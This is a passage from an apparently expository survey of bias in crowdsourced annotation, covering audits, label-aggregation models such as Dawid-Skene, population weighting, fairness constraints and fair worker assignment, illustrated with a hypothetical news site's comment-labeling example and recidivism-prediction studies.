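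To check for presentation bias, an auditor needs the instructions workers saw. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 language benchmarks with what the workers wrote. The examples often shared a pattern, such as the same opening words, and workers reproduced it in the data. Models trained on these data struggled with questions that departed from the pattern. Such a comparison has no control group of workers who saw other examples, so it can't measure exactly how much of a pattern came from the instructions and how much from the task itself.

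The problem also appears in newer datasets written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the premise-free test on three such datasets, and classifiers could again predict labels without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI, so the models may share habits that differ from people's. Replacing crowdworkers with language models may therefore only change which clues reveal the label.

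Preference data, in which workers choose between chatbot replies, could be audited in a similar way. A classifier that sees two replies but not the user's message should be poor at predicting which one the worker chose. If it predicts well, workers may be rewarding length or tone, although they may also reasonably prefer clear prose whatever the question was. The effect of screen position is simpler to check. In the earlier example, workers chose the left-hand answer without reading in a fifth of comparisons. If the requester shuffles the sides, the left-hand answer wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that would be easy to detect in 1,000 comparisons. But the auditor can only check this if the requester recorded which reply was on the left.

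### Asking a crowd what looks odd

All of these tests start from a suspicion. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Detection of Sampling Biases in Image Datasets*, proposed a way to find biases that the auditor has not thought of. Kalananthan, Kichutkin and colleagues (2024), in *MindSet*, describe its three steps and provide a web tool for running it:

1. Workers look at a random sample of the images and write a question and answer about something the images have in common, such as "Which way are the planes facing?" and "Right". The organisers merge questions that mean the same thing.
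2. Workers see the questions with new random samples. They answer a question only if at least half of the images share the answer, and otherwise skip it.
3. Workers judge whether each resulting statement, such as "planes face right", is true of the real world or only of the dataset.

Hu and colleagues report that crowds found biases that the researchers had planted in artificial datasets, as well as other biases in real datasets. The method doesn't need worker identifiers or labels. It detects a skewed choice of items, so it can detect population bias only when the workers supplied the data themselves, for instance if they all photographed their own kitchens.

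The rule in the second step makes the audit insensitive to moderate skews. If a feature appears in 60% of the dataset's images, it will appear in at least half the images on a screen of 15 about 79% of the time. If it appears in 30%, that will happen only 5% of the time, even if 30% is triple its real-world rate. The third step uses the workers' rough impressions as the reference population. Workers may know that most nurses are women without knowing whether the share is 80% or 95%. Kalananthan and colleagues warn that a narrow group of participants would report only the biases visible from its own perspective, so the audit can itself have a population bias.

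An audit can also have a presentation bias. Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to name stereotypes that an image dataset might contain, without showing them any images. The first version offered the categories race, gender, class and "other", and the overwhelming majority of suggestions fell into the first three. Many were also vague, and 16% were under three words long. After the researchers removed the categories and asked for situations that a photograph could show, only about 5% of responses were that short.

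### Counting the groups that are missing

It is much harder to notice what a sample of images lacks than what it has too much of. A coverage test checks whether a dataset contains at least a set number of items from a given group. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) devised a version for photographs that have no labels describing the people in them.

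Showing that a group is present is easy, because the auditor can stop after finding, say, 50 women. Showing that it is missing could mean checking every image. Mousavi and colleagues therefore ask about sets: "Does this group of 50 pictures contain any women?" If the answer is no, one question has dealt with 50 images. If it is yes, the program splits the set in half and asks again. When the first half turns out to contain no women, the second half must contain at least one, so the program can skip that question. It stops when it has found enough women or run out of images. For N images, sets of n and a threshold of t, the number of questions in the worst case grows in line with:

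N ÷ n + t × log n

Any method that relies on such questions needs at least N ÷ n of them to guarantee an answer, since every image has to appear in at least one set.

In a Mechanical Turk trial with 1,522 portraits, 215 of which showed women, the program needed 74 questions to establish that there were at least 50 women. Asking about one picture at a time took 342 questions. Three workers answered each question, and across all the trials 1.36% of answers were wrong.

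This was a fairly easy case because the number of women was well above the threshold. Mousavi and colleagues list an upper bound of 115 questions for it, but that figure uses base-10 logarithms. Repeated halving requires base 2, which gives about 313, and even that is a rough guide because the formula leaves out constant factors. On a set of 3,000 faces with only 20 women, the program needed 221 questions, more than the 145 that the base-10 formula gives.

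Software that guesses gender from faces would be cheaper, but it can be wrong in the cases that matter to the audit. On those 3,000 faces, one such program classified 96.5% of the people correctly, yet only 8% of the faces it labeled female were women.

A gap in coverage doesn't always do much damage. Mousavi and colleagues trained a model to detect closed eyes using only pictures of people without glasses. It was right 91.5% of the time overall but only 81% of the time for people with glasses, and adding a few pictures of people with glasses narrowed the difference. But when they trained a gender classifier only on White faces, its accuracy for Black faces was just one point below its overall accuracy.

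The test requires a list of groups and a threshold, and it doesn't cover groups that the auditor left off the list. It also doesn't compare the dataset with a target population, so a collection with 50 women and 99,950 men would pass. To check the judges instead of the sources, an auditor who has the workers' profiles can count how many workers from each group labelled each item. Such a count would find, for example, the half of the news site's comments that no older worker had labelled.

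### Changing the race or gender in an item

Whether workers treat groups differently is another matter, and a well-covered dataset can still have prejudiced labels. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, propose to test each worker with pairs of items that differ in one respect. In their example, a worker rates from 1 to 5 how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One profile describes Melvin Stewart, a 44-year-old Black man charged with burglary. Much later, the same worker sees William Mulligan, who is White and 43 and has the same charge and record. The changes in name and age are there to keep the worker from recognising the pair and answering more carefully. The worker's score is the average size of the difference between the two ratings:

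bias score = sum of |rating of original − rating of altered copy| ÷ number of pairs

A score of zero means the worker always treated the two versions alike. Unlike gold tasks, the method needs no correct answers, so it suits subjective tasks. Ghai and colleagues suggest that requesters could drop workers with high scores or give their labels less weight.

They propose this but have not tested it. The formula counts carelessness as prejudice. A worker who favours no one but, about half the time, gives the same profile a 3 one day and a 4 the next will score around 0.5. Keeping the sign of each difference would let such slips cancel out, and repeating a few items unchanged would show how consistent the worker is. The disguise also adds other differences, since a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

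The two versions also may not always deserve the same label. Ghai and colleagues pair "Women are such hypocrites" with "Men are such hypocrites". If the news site's readers find one more offensive, a worker who agrees with them gets a high score despite representing them well. The test can therefore identify workers who respond to race or gender, but it can't detect population bias until someone gives the same pairs to a sample of the target population. Most finished datasets can't be tested this way, because the requester has to include the pairs during collection or be able to find the same workers again.

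### What the published files allow

Checks for presentation bias often require similar foresight. In a paper for the workshop that Hettiachchi and colleagues organised, Draws and colleagues suggest testing whether workers rate search results as more extreme when the titles are in capital letters. An auditor can run this test only if the requester kept the page as workers saw it, just as an auditor can make a comparison with workers' own opinions only if the requester asked for them. The checks an auditor can run therefore depend mostly on what the dataset's creators recorded and released.

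| What the release adds | What an auditor can then check |
|---|---|
| Items with one majority label each | Clues in the text, groups missing from the items |
| Every worker's label | How much workers disagreed on each item |
| Worker identifiers | Whether a few people did most of the work, and their habits |
| Workers' traits | Whether groups labelled differently and, given a target population, the population bias |
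| Screen version, order and suggestions shown | Whether labels vary with the presentation |

Many datasets are released with only the majority labels (the first row), which aren't enough to check for population bias. In the news site's example, majority votes from the lopsided pool marked 27% of comments as offensive, when a balanced pool would have marked 35%. The same file could have come from workers who all objected to the same 27% of comments, in which case the make-up of the pool would have made no difference. No calculation on the majority labels can distinguish the two cases.

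An auditor can still pay a new, well-documented pool of workers to relabel a sample, as Pei and Jurgens did when they compared their ratings with an earlier dataset's scores. But unless the auditor can reproduce the original task exactly, any difference in the labels could come from a change in how the task was presented as easily as from the change in workers.

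## Statistical correction after collection

After collecting labels, a requester can no longer choose the workers or rewrite the question, but can still count the labels differently. The best way to count them depends on the goal, which may be to recover a true answer despite the workers' mistakes, to reproduce the views of a target population, or to equalise outcomes among the people the items describe.

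### Estimating each worker's error rates

Majority vote implicitly treats workers as equally reliable and independent of one another (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review). The best-known alternative began with medical records, when Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true condition.

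Their model gives each worker a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the worker gives each answer to items of each true type. One worker might recognise 90% of harmless comments but only 60% of offensive ones. A requester who knew the true labels could fill in these tables by counting, and one who knew the tables could work out the most probable labels. The requester knows neither, so the method alternates between them:

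1. Start with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as true and count how often each worker gives each answer.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the workers' rates together:

probability of a label ∝ share of items with that label × product of the rates at which such items get the answers the workers gave

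The multiplication is valid only if workers' errors are independent given the true label. The method clearly helps under favourable conditions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre workers, with three labels per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7%. In a second simulation, where workers' error rates differed between the two classes, majority vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%.

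The method does badly when most workers share an error. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each label the same 100 comments for the news site. Carol always agrees with the site's readers, and Ann and Ben do too, except that they miss sarcasm.

| Comments | Ann | Ben | Carol | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 20 openly offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
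| 20 sarcastic | harmless | harmless | offensive | offensive |

The majority vote labels the sarcastic comments harmless, which makes 80 harmless comments and 20 offensive ones. By those labels, Ann and Ben appear to have made no mistakes, while Carol appears to have wrongly objected to 20 of the 80 harmless comments, or 25%. In step 3, the score for "harmless" on a sarcastic comment is 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.2. The score for "offensive" is 0.2 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, because Ann and Ben supposedly never miss an offensive comment. The method now gives the sarcastic comments a 100% probability of being harmless, and another round does not change this, whereas a majority vote would at least have left the two-to-one split visible.

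Under a model that assumes annotators make mistakes independently, this wrong account, in which Ann and Ben are perfect and Carol is careless, fits the labels better than the true one. Ann and Ben each miss 20 of the 40 offensive comments, and they miss the same 20. If their misses were independent, they would share only about 10. If Ann and Ben are younger and Carol is older, the model has treated a difference between age groups as a mistake by the minority.

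Allowing for how hard each item is doesn't solve this. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as an exam without an answer key, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the worker's ability minus the item's difficulty. The paper's simpler models fit the workers' labels equally well if every inferred answer is reversed and the able workers are treated as incompetent. Because the labels alone can't show which version is right, the method needs a sensible starting point, and the paper uses the majority vote.

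Aggregation methods also produce confidence scores, which a requester may want to use to pick comments for review. Majority vote's confidence is the winning label's share of the votes, which can be too low. If three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time split two to one, the majority has 67% of the votes but is right 80% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 39 datasets labelled by people. Majority vote was underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Dawid-Skene was overconfident, with a gap of 13.6 points, probably in part because it counts shared mistakes as independent evidence.

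Singer and colleagues reduced Dawid-Skene's gap to 5.9 points with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The requester chooses the power using items with known answers. This makes the confidence figures more accurate but never changes which label is most probable, so the sarcastic comments would still be labeled harmless.

### Errors that depend on the item

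Some items mislead most annotators. Galaxy Zoo 2, a citizen-science project, asked volunteers whether a picture showed a smooth galaxy, a disc or an artefact. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer on 23% of the galaxies. Since 73% of the galaxies were discs, answering "disc" every time would have been almost as accurate as the majority. The accuracy of Dawid-Skene fell when the number of votes per galaxy rose above three.

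Kamar and colleagues compare such errors to optical illusions. Their remedy is to let the error rates depend on measurable features of the item. They had 52 features for each galaxy, such as its size, which software had extracted from the images. Their fullest model mixes two sets of error rates:

chance of an answer = m × shared rate for items with these features + (1 − m) × worker's own rate

The shared rate comes from a regression on the features. The model is fitted with a separate m for each worker, with a higher starting value for workers who have labelled few items, because there is little data on them. It uses experts' answers to some of the items to identify where the crowd goes wrong, then applies that pattern to the rest.

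In one run with 1,000 galaxies, the researchers gave the model reference answers for half of them and tested it on the other half. Majority vote was right 76% of the time and the model 94%. The model corrected three-quarters of the majority's mistakes and was wrong on only one galaxy that the majority got right.

The test probably favoured the model somewhat. The reference answers seem to come from a correction that experts had worked out by hand, after finding that three of the same 52 features were linked to volunteers' errors, so the model was partly relearning an existing rule. Its advantage also depended on having some reference answers to learn from. Having experts label the items the model was least certain about raised accuracy faster than having them label items chosen at random.

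The news site could try the same thing by asking a panel of readers to judge a few hundred of the comments. If its software could detect sarcasm, the model might learn that workers overlook it. Without a feature related to sarcasm, the model could not identify which of the other comments needed correcting.

### Weighting workers to match a population

Weighting starts from a different diagnosis, in which nobody has made a mistake but some groups have too many votes. Each label from a group gets the weight:

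weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the pool

In the opening example, younger people are half of the readers but supply 80% of the labels, so their weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Older workers get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share of "offensive" labels is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is the target.

The price is a less precise estimate, because half of the result now rests on a fifth of the labels. The usual measure of the loss is the effective number of labels:

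effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With 1,000 labels, this gives 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640. The ratio of 1,000 to 640, about 1.56, is the design effect, a measure associated with the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The site paid for 1,000 labels but got only as much information as 640 equally weighted labels would provide. If it had collected 500 labels from each age group, every weight would have been 1 and it would have lost no information.

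The formula assumes that labels are independent and vary equally in both groups. Older workers' labels vary slightly more in this example, so the true figure is nearer 608. It could be far lower if only four people produced the older workers' 200 labels, because weighting would then multiply the influence of those four people's habits by 2.5.

Weighting is still worthwhile here because it removes a bias of six points and raises the typical random error only from about 1.5 points to 1.9. But if the age groups had differed by less than about four points, weighting 1,000 labels would have added more random error than the bias it removed. With more labels, smaller differences become worth correcting.

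No weight can help if a group is absent, because there is nothing to multiply. The same goes for the half of the news site's comments that no older worker labelled. The site can correct its overall rate but not the verdict on each of those comments. (A requester can also combine a small number of human labels with a model's labels, a method that comes up later among the tests on stored labels.)

Weighting also fails when the group's members in the pool are not typical of it. Suppose that older workers, unlike older readers, are used to harsh comments online and call only 20% of the comments offensive. Weighting would then lower the overall rate from 28% to 25%, further from the target of 40%.

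The choice of traits also matters because attitudes can affect labels more than demographics do. A national census doesn't record attitudes, such as those towards free speech. To correct for them, a requester would need a good survey of the target population and would have to ask the workers the same questions.

### Copying labels before training

The news site wants a filter as well as a percentage, so the weights must be used in training the model. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose copying labels from under-represented workers. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates the weights above, multiplies them by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers and repeats each label that many times. In the opening example, multiplying by 1.6 gives weights of 1 and 4, so each older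 worker's label would appear four times. The file would grow from 1,000 rows to 1,600 but would still contain only as much information as 640 labels.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method with simulated workers. They took 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on screen layout and calculated how often real workers had called each one offensive. They then invented a population in which half of the people were less likely than this to object (type A) and half were more likely (type B). The difference ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points in each direction. Four sets of labels came from this population:

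| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

At the largest difference between the two types, the smaller unbalanced set should underestimate the rate by about 10 points and the larger one by about 15, except for tweets whose rate is already close to 0% or 100%. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on each set and compared its predicted probabilities with the original workers' rates on 500 other tweets. As the difference grew, predictions from the unbalanced sets got worse, while those from the PAIR set stayed about as good as those from the representative set.

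The choice of training data made little difference to the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags. A filter that only blocks or publishes might therefore gain little from PAIR. A site that uses the probabilities, for example to decide which comments a moderator should read first, would benefit more.

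PAIR did not help with hate speech, a label the original workers had applied in only 16.7% of cases. For some of the simulated differences, even the unbalanced sets gave better probabilities than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label together with their design, and an example shows how the design could have this effect. If no original worker called a tweet hateful and the simulated difference is 20 points, type B people now call it hateful 20% of the time, but the rate for type A people can't go below zero, so the population average is 10%. The test's target is still 0%, so a pool with too few type B workers scores better. On tweets that had divided the original workers fairly evenly, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR looked better for both kinds of label.

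The simulation was also ideal for weighting in one respect, because group membership was the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's group. Real workers sometimes misreport their traits, and the recorded traits may not be the ones that affect the labels.

### Equal outcomes for the people in the items

Other methods deal with the people the items are about, such as the defendants in the reoffending task, whereas weighting deals with the people who judge. These methods usually aim for demographic parity, which means that the rate of "yes" labels is the same for each group or differs by no more than a chosen limit.

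*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority vote can widen such gaps when the crowd is small. For example, suppose each worker predicts reoffending for 60% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants. If the votes within each race were independent, a majority vote of three workers would predict it for 65% and 35%, widening the gap from 20 points to 30. Real workers also consider the facts of each case, which limits this growth. Singer and colleagues prove that the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true answers as the number of sufficiently accurate workers grows.

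The true answers may themselves differ between groups, so the researchers add a correction called FairCrowd. An aggregation method first estimates the probability that each item deserves a "yes", and a requester would normally accept anything above 0.5. FairCrowd raises this cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other until the gap is within the limit:

cut-off = 0.5 ± β ÷ (2 × group's share of the items)

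The number β is the smallest adjustment that works. With two equal groups and β = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. A few votes can produce only a few different probabilities, so many items may fall exactly on a cut-off. The method uses a weighted lottery for those items.

If the estimated probabilities are correct, FairCrowd is guaranteed to make no more errors than any other rule that respects the limit. If they are wrong, the requester still gets parity but may lose more accuracy than necessary. In tests on simulated data, data on 1,000 real defendants, and 5,000 online comments, FairCrowd scored a higher F1 than an earlier method that flips labels until the rates match, especially when the limit was strict. Parity usually lowered the F1 score, but with majority vote on the defendant data the score stayed about the same.

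This correction has a different aim from weighting, and the two can have opposite effects. Suppose half of the news site's comments mention a minority. Younger workers call 36% of those comments offensive and 24% of the others. The figures for older workers are 60% and 40%.

| | Comments mentioning a minority | Other comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers think | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| Lopsided pool | 41% | 27% | 34% |
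| Lopsided pool, weighted | 48% | 32% | 40% |
| Lopsided pool, with parity | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The last row assumes that the correction does not change the overall rate. Weighting reproduces the readers' view that comments about minorities are more often offensive. Parity removes that difference and leaves the labels too lenient overall. Parity would make more sense if the difference came from prejudice, as it might when workers judge defendants. A requester has to decide whether it does, since the labels could be the same either way.

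### Models that keep groups apart

A requester can train a model to predict each group's view and combine the predictions later, instead of merging the workers' views before training. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes several earlier attempts. Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) predicts individual workers' labels. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method, adding a description of the worker to the model's input text.

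Gupta and colleagues published a model in November 2026 that has one shared part that reads the text, a separate output for each group of workers, and another for each group that a post might target. It predicts how Asian workers would judge a post about Black people by adding the output for Asian workers to the output for Black targets. Each label in training adjusts only the shared part and the two outputs concerned. With four groups of workers and four groups of targets, the model needs eight outputs instead of the sixteen required to give every pairing its own.

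The requester chooses how much each group counts when using the model:

final probability = sum over worker groups of (chosen weight × predicted probability for that group)

Weights equal to population shares would aim to represent the target population, much as ordinary weighting does. The requester could instead give all the weight to the group that a post attacks. This addresses the concern that a straight majority might rate anti-gay tweets as safe. A site can also change the weights without retraining.

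In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to workers from the targeted group. Their model's F1, averaged across groups, was 0.65 on a collection of social media posts, compared with 0.55 for the method that adds a description of the worker and 0.49 for a model with outputs only for the targets. The share of hateful posts that their model caught varied by 17 points between groups, compared with 23 and 29 points for the other two. When software predicted whom each post targeted, their model's F1 fell to 0.59 but remained the highest of the three.

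These results don't test whether the model can reproduce the views of a whole population, because the researchers didn't use population weights. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the workers' groups and how much from the model's design. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this in their work by randomly reassigning workers to groups, but neither of the two comparison models here provides that control.

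Sparse data limits this approach as it limits weighting. A requester can't give weight to an output without data to train it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because too few labels paired these groups as workers and targets.

### Why presentation effects remain

All of these methods can fail to remove a shared presentation effect. Weighting corrects only the pool, so the result still includes the five points that the news site's loaded question adds. PAIR copies the effect along with the labels, and a model with separate outputs learns it in every output. Dawid-Skene counts it as part of the truth because the workers agree. Parity can equalise two groups' rates without showing that both are too high.

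The labels don't contain the information needed to separate population bias from presentation bias, so a more sophisticated formula can't separate them either. For example, readers who find 40% of the comments offensive but answer a loaded question can produce the same overall rate as readers who find 45% offensive and answer a neutral one.

The requester can correct for presentation bias if it showed different versions of the task to randomly chosen workers and recorded who saw which. The difference between the labels from each version estimates the effect of presentation, and the requester can subtract it after deciding which version is neutral. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, the site would need about 1,500 independent labels for each version, although using the same comments in both would reduce that number. Both age groups must also see both versions. If only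 younger workers saw the loaded question, nobody could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of age.

Reference answers can serve the same purpose if they were collected using a better presentation. Kamar and colleagues' method could in principle correct for a loaded question if the site's panel of readers had answered a neutral version. If the panel had also seen the loaded version, its answers would make the error look correct.

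*Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* describes a correction for one kind of presentation bias, the influence that comments on the same page have on one another's labels. In the model, a worker sometimes judges each comment on its own and otherwise ranks the comments on the page and marks only the worst few. The researchers estimated these habits from pages that experts had also labelled, then used the estimates to infer each comment's likely label from the workers' answers.

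The researchers applied the model to comments on LinkedIn posts, which workers had checked five at a time for spam and other inappropriate content. They estimated that workers judged comments independently about 79% of the time. When workers compared the comments with each other, they usually marked nothing on the page and seldom marked more than one comment, so they would miss many bad comments on pages that had several. Majority vote caught under 80% of the inappropriate comments. Lowering the number of votes needed to flag a comment raised this to about 85%, and the model reached 87%, with 93% of its flags correct. In the researchers' simulations, collecting more labels without such a correction made majority vote less accurate.

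The correction was possible because the file recorded which comments had appeared together, and because experts had supplied answers for comparison. But those experts used the same instructions and interface as the crowd. If the neighbouring comments influenced them too, the reference answers contain some of the bias the model was supposed to remove.

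## Task assignment in theory: choosing workers under a fairness constraint

The corrections in the last section apply to labels that already exist. A requester can also change which labels are collected by deciding in advance which workers get which tasks, for example by reserving places for groups that are underrepresented in the pool. Most theoretical work on task assignment tries to make labels more accurate, but a more accurate pool of workers can be less representative.

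### Which task, which item and how many workers

On most platforms, workers browse the open tasks and take whichever they like, so each job goes to whoever comes first. Hettiachchi and colleagues distinguish three decisions that could replace this arrangement. Heterogeneous task assignment settles which kind of task a worker gets, such as judging comments or transcribing audio. Question assignment settles which items within a task the worker sees, and plurality assignment settles how many workers answer each item. (They count the division of the budget as a fourth problem, though some methods treat it as part of the others.)

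About half of the news site's comments had no label from an older worker. If the site only collected more labels, it would need 14 per comment instead of three for 95% of the comments to have one. Question assignment would cost much less because it still needs only three labels per comment. If the site gives one of the three places on every comment to an older worker and the other two to younger ones, every comment has a label from an older worker, and the measured share of "offensive" labels rises from 34% to about 37%. If half of the comments get two older workers instead of one, the share reaches the target of 40%, but older workers then have to do half of the labelling instead of a fifth, so the job would probably take longer.

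In an overview of about 25 task assignment methods by Hettiachchi and colleagues, only one has fairness among its aims. They consider an assignment good if it gives a worker the tasks or items on which that worker is likely to produce better results, and most of the methods they review measure this by accuracy.

### How a search for accuracy narrows the pool

*The wisdom of minority* (2014) proposes finding the group of workers that does a task best. The requester gives part of the job to everybody and records traits such as age, education and college major. If one group is more accurate on average, the requester sends it the rest of the work. On real datasets, this method made the final labels significantly more accurate for the same budget, and sometimes for a smaller one. The method saves money because the requester can pick promising workers before they have done any of the task.

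A related Microsoft patent, *Worker group identification*, describes two ways to find the group. In the top-down version, as Zhao, Fuxman and Li (2020) explain it, the software picks the trait most closely related to accuracy, ranks its values (such as different college majors) and keeps the workers with the best one. If too few workers qualify, it adds those with the next-best values. The bottom-up version uses a regression to predict each worker's accuracy:

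predicted accuracy = baseline + sum over traits of (trait's coefficient × worker's value on that trait)

The software then ranks the workers and keeps the best. Zhao and colleagues include gender, age and ethnic background among the possible traits. Finally, the software trains a model on the chosen group's labels.

On a task with correct answers, this may be what the requester wants. Workers in their early fifties did better than the youngest on POPQUORN's reading test, for instance, so a requester might reasonably recruit more of them. But a group's average is only a rough predictor of an individual's accuracy. Suppose two groups average 75% and 70% accuracy, and accuracy within each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. About 31% of the weaker group are then more accurate than the average member of the stronger one, and a requester who excludes the weaker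 group loses all of them.

The method could make the news site's data more biased if the site measured accuracy by agreement with the majority. Suppose, for simplicity, that every comment has a 30% chance of being labeled "offensive" by a younger worker and a 50% chance by an older one. With enough labels on each comment, the majority label is always "harmless". Younger workers agree with it 70% of the time and older workers 50% of the time, so younger workers look 20 points more accurate and get all the remaining work. The share of "offensive" labels in that work falls to 30%, further from the readers' 40% than the original pool's 34%. Starting with a balanced pool wouldn't help, because only 40% of its labels would be "offensive". The majority label would still be "harmless", and younger workers would again get the remaining work.

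Hettiachchi and colleagues consider targeting groups this way impractical and costly on a large platform with workers of many backgrounds. They also warn that estimating workers' performance from their demographics can lead to discrimination, with some groups getting less work.

Plurality assignment can distort the data by affecting which items get finished. Many methods stop collecting labels on an item once workers clearly agree, and some also drop items where agreement looks unlikely. Suppose the news site counts a comment as finished if its first three labels agree, and leaves out the rest. Half of the comments are clear, with 95% of workers giving the same answer, and half are contested, with 60% of workers calling them offensive. About 86% of the clear comments and 28% of the contested ones will finish, so contested comments make up only a quarter of the finished set. Of the contested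 comments that finish, 77% have three "offensive" labels, although only 60% of workers consider them offensive. A filter trained on the finished comments would have too few contested examples, and the labels would make those examples look more clear-cut than they are.

Other methods collect fewer labels for easy comments so they can collect more for contested ones. A simple average of all the labels then gives the contested comments too much weight, although averaging within each comment first would largely fix that. In either case, the site needs a record of the stopping rule to account for its effect.

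### A crowd that predicts reoffending

Research on fair assignment has concentrated on judgements about defendants. In a 2018 study, Dressel and Farid asked 400 workers on Mechanical Turk to predict whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), each worker read 50 short descriptions, with details such as the defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, and learned after each prediction whether it was right.

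The workers' predictions were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth's announcement of the results, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), reports that pooling 20 workers' predictions for each of 1,000 defendants raised this to 67%. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess risk, was right 65.2% of the time, a statistical tie. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 86% of the time. The much smaller gain suggests that the workers shared many mistakes.

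The workers' mistakes also differed by the defendant's race. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) focuses on the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the workers expected to reoffend. In Dressel and Farid's data, this rate differed significantly between Black and White defendants, by nearly as much as it did for COMPAS. The same was true of the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the workers expected not to reoffend. Leaving race out of the descriptions made little difference.

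### Matching judges to defendants

In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018), which came before Goel and Faltings's work, Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez asked whether human decisions would improve if a computer chose who made them. In their model, every judge knows each defendant's true chance of reoffending, p, and detains anyone whose p reaches the judge's own threshold. Some judges are stricter than others, and a judge may have different thresholds for Black and White defendants. Detaining someone is worth p − c, where c is set by the cost of detention, so the ideal threshold is c. In each round, the computer assigns each defendant a different judge so as to maximize the total value of the decisions.

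Suppose c is 0.5, and two defendants have risks of 0.6 and 0.4. One judge detains anyone with a risk of 0.3 or more, and the other detains only those at 0.7 or above. If the strict judge gets the riskier defendant, only that defendant goes to jail, and the decisions are worth 0.1 in total. Swapping the judges sends the less risky defendant to jail instead, and the total is −0.1. The better pairing gives the same result as an ideal judge, although neither judge has the right threshold.

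To keep decisions fair, Valera and colleagues limit how far each race's release rate may depart from the rate under an ideal fair rule. This requires enough lenient and enough strict judges in the pool, and at least twice as many judges as cases in each round.

The computer may have to learn the judges' thresholds while assigning cases. If it always acts on its best guess, it may never give cases to a judge it wrongly rates as too strict, and so never correct the error. Valera and colleagues prove that the total loss can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their solution is posterior sampling, in which the computer draws each threshold at random from the values that still seem plausible, so a judge about whom little is known occasionally gets a case. With this method, the expected total loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

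Valera and colleagues tested the method on the Broward County data, using simulated judges because the dataset does not identify the real ones. The method assigned 20 defendants at a time to a pool of 60 judges, and the decisions were more useful and fairer than under random assignment. Fair pairings were easier to find when the pool included both harsh and lenient judges. The method could still find fair pairings when half of the judges had thresholds that differed by race.

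The method finds a judge who can be expected to give the preferred answer. A court with reliable risk scores could apply the ideal threshold directly, although there may be legal reasons to leave the decision to a judge. Crowdsourcing has no such scores, and Goel and Faltings point out that requesters ask the crowd precisely because they need to find the right label for each item.

### A lottery over workers

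Goel and Faltings describe each worker with two tables of error rates (the confusion matrices of the Dawid-Skene model), one for each value of a sensitive attribute of the item, such as the defendant's race. A worker whose two tables are identical makes each kind of mistake equally often for both races.

The requester then sets a policy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each worker. Whenever an item comes up, a lottery with these probabilities picks who labels it. The error rates of the whole dataset are therefore weighted averages:

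policy's error rate for a race = sum over workers of (worker's probability × worker's error rate for that race)

The policy should maximise expected accuracy, which is a similar weighted average. To calculate it, the requester has to know roughly how common each race is among the items and how often "yes" is the right answer for each. The solution must also meet several conditions:

- The probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative.
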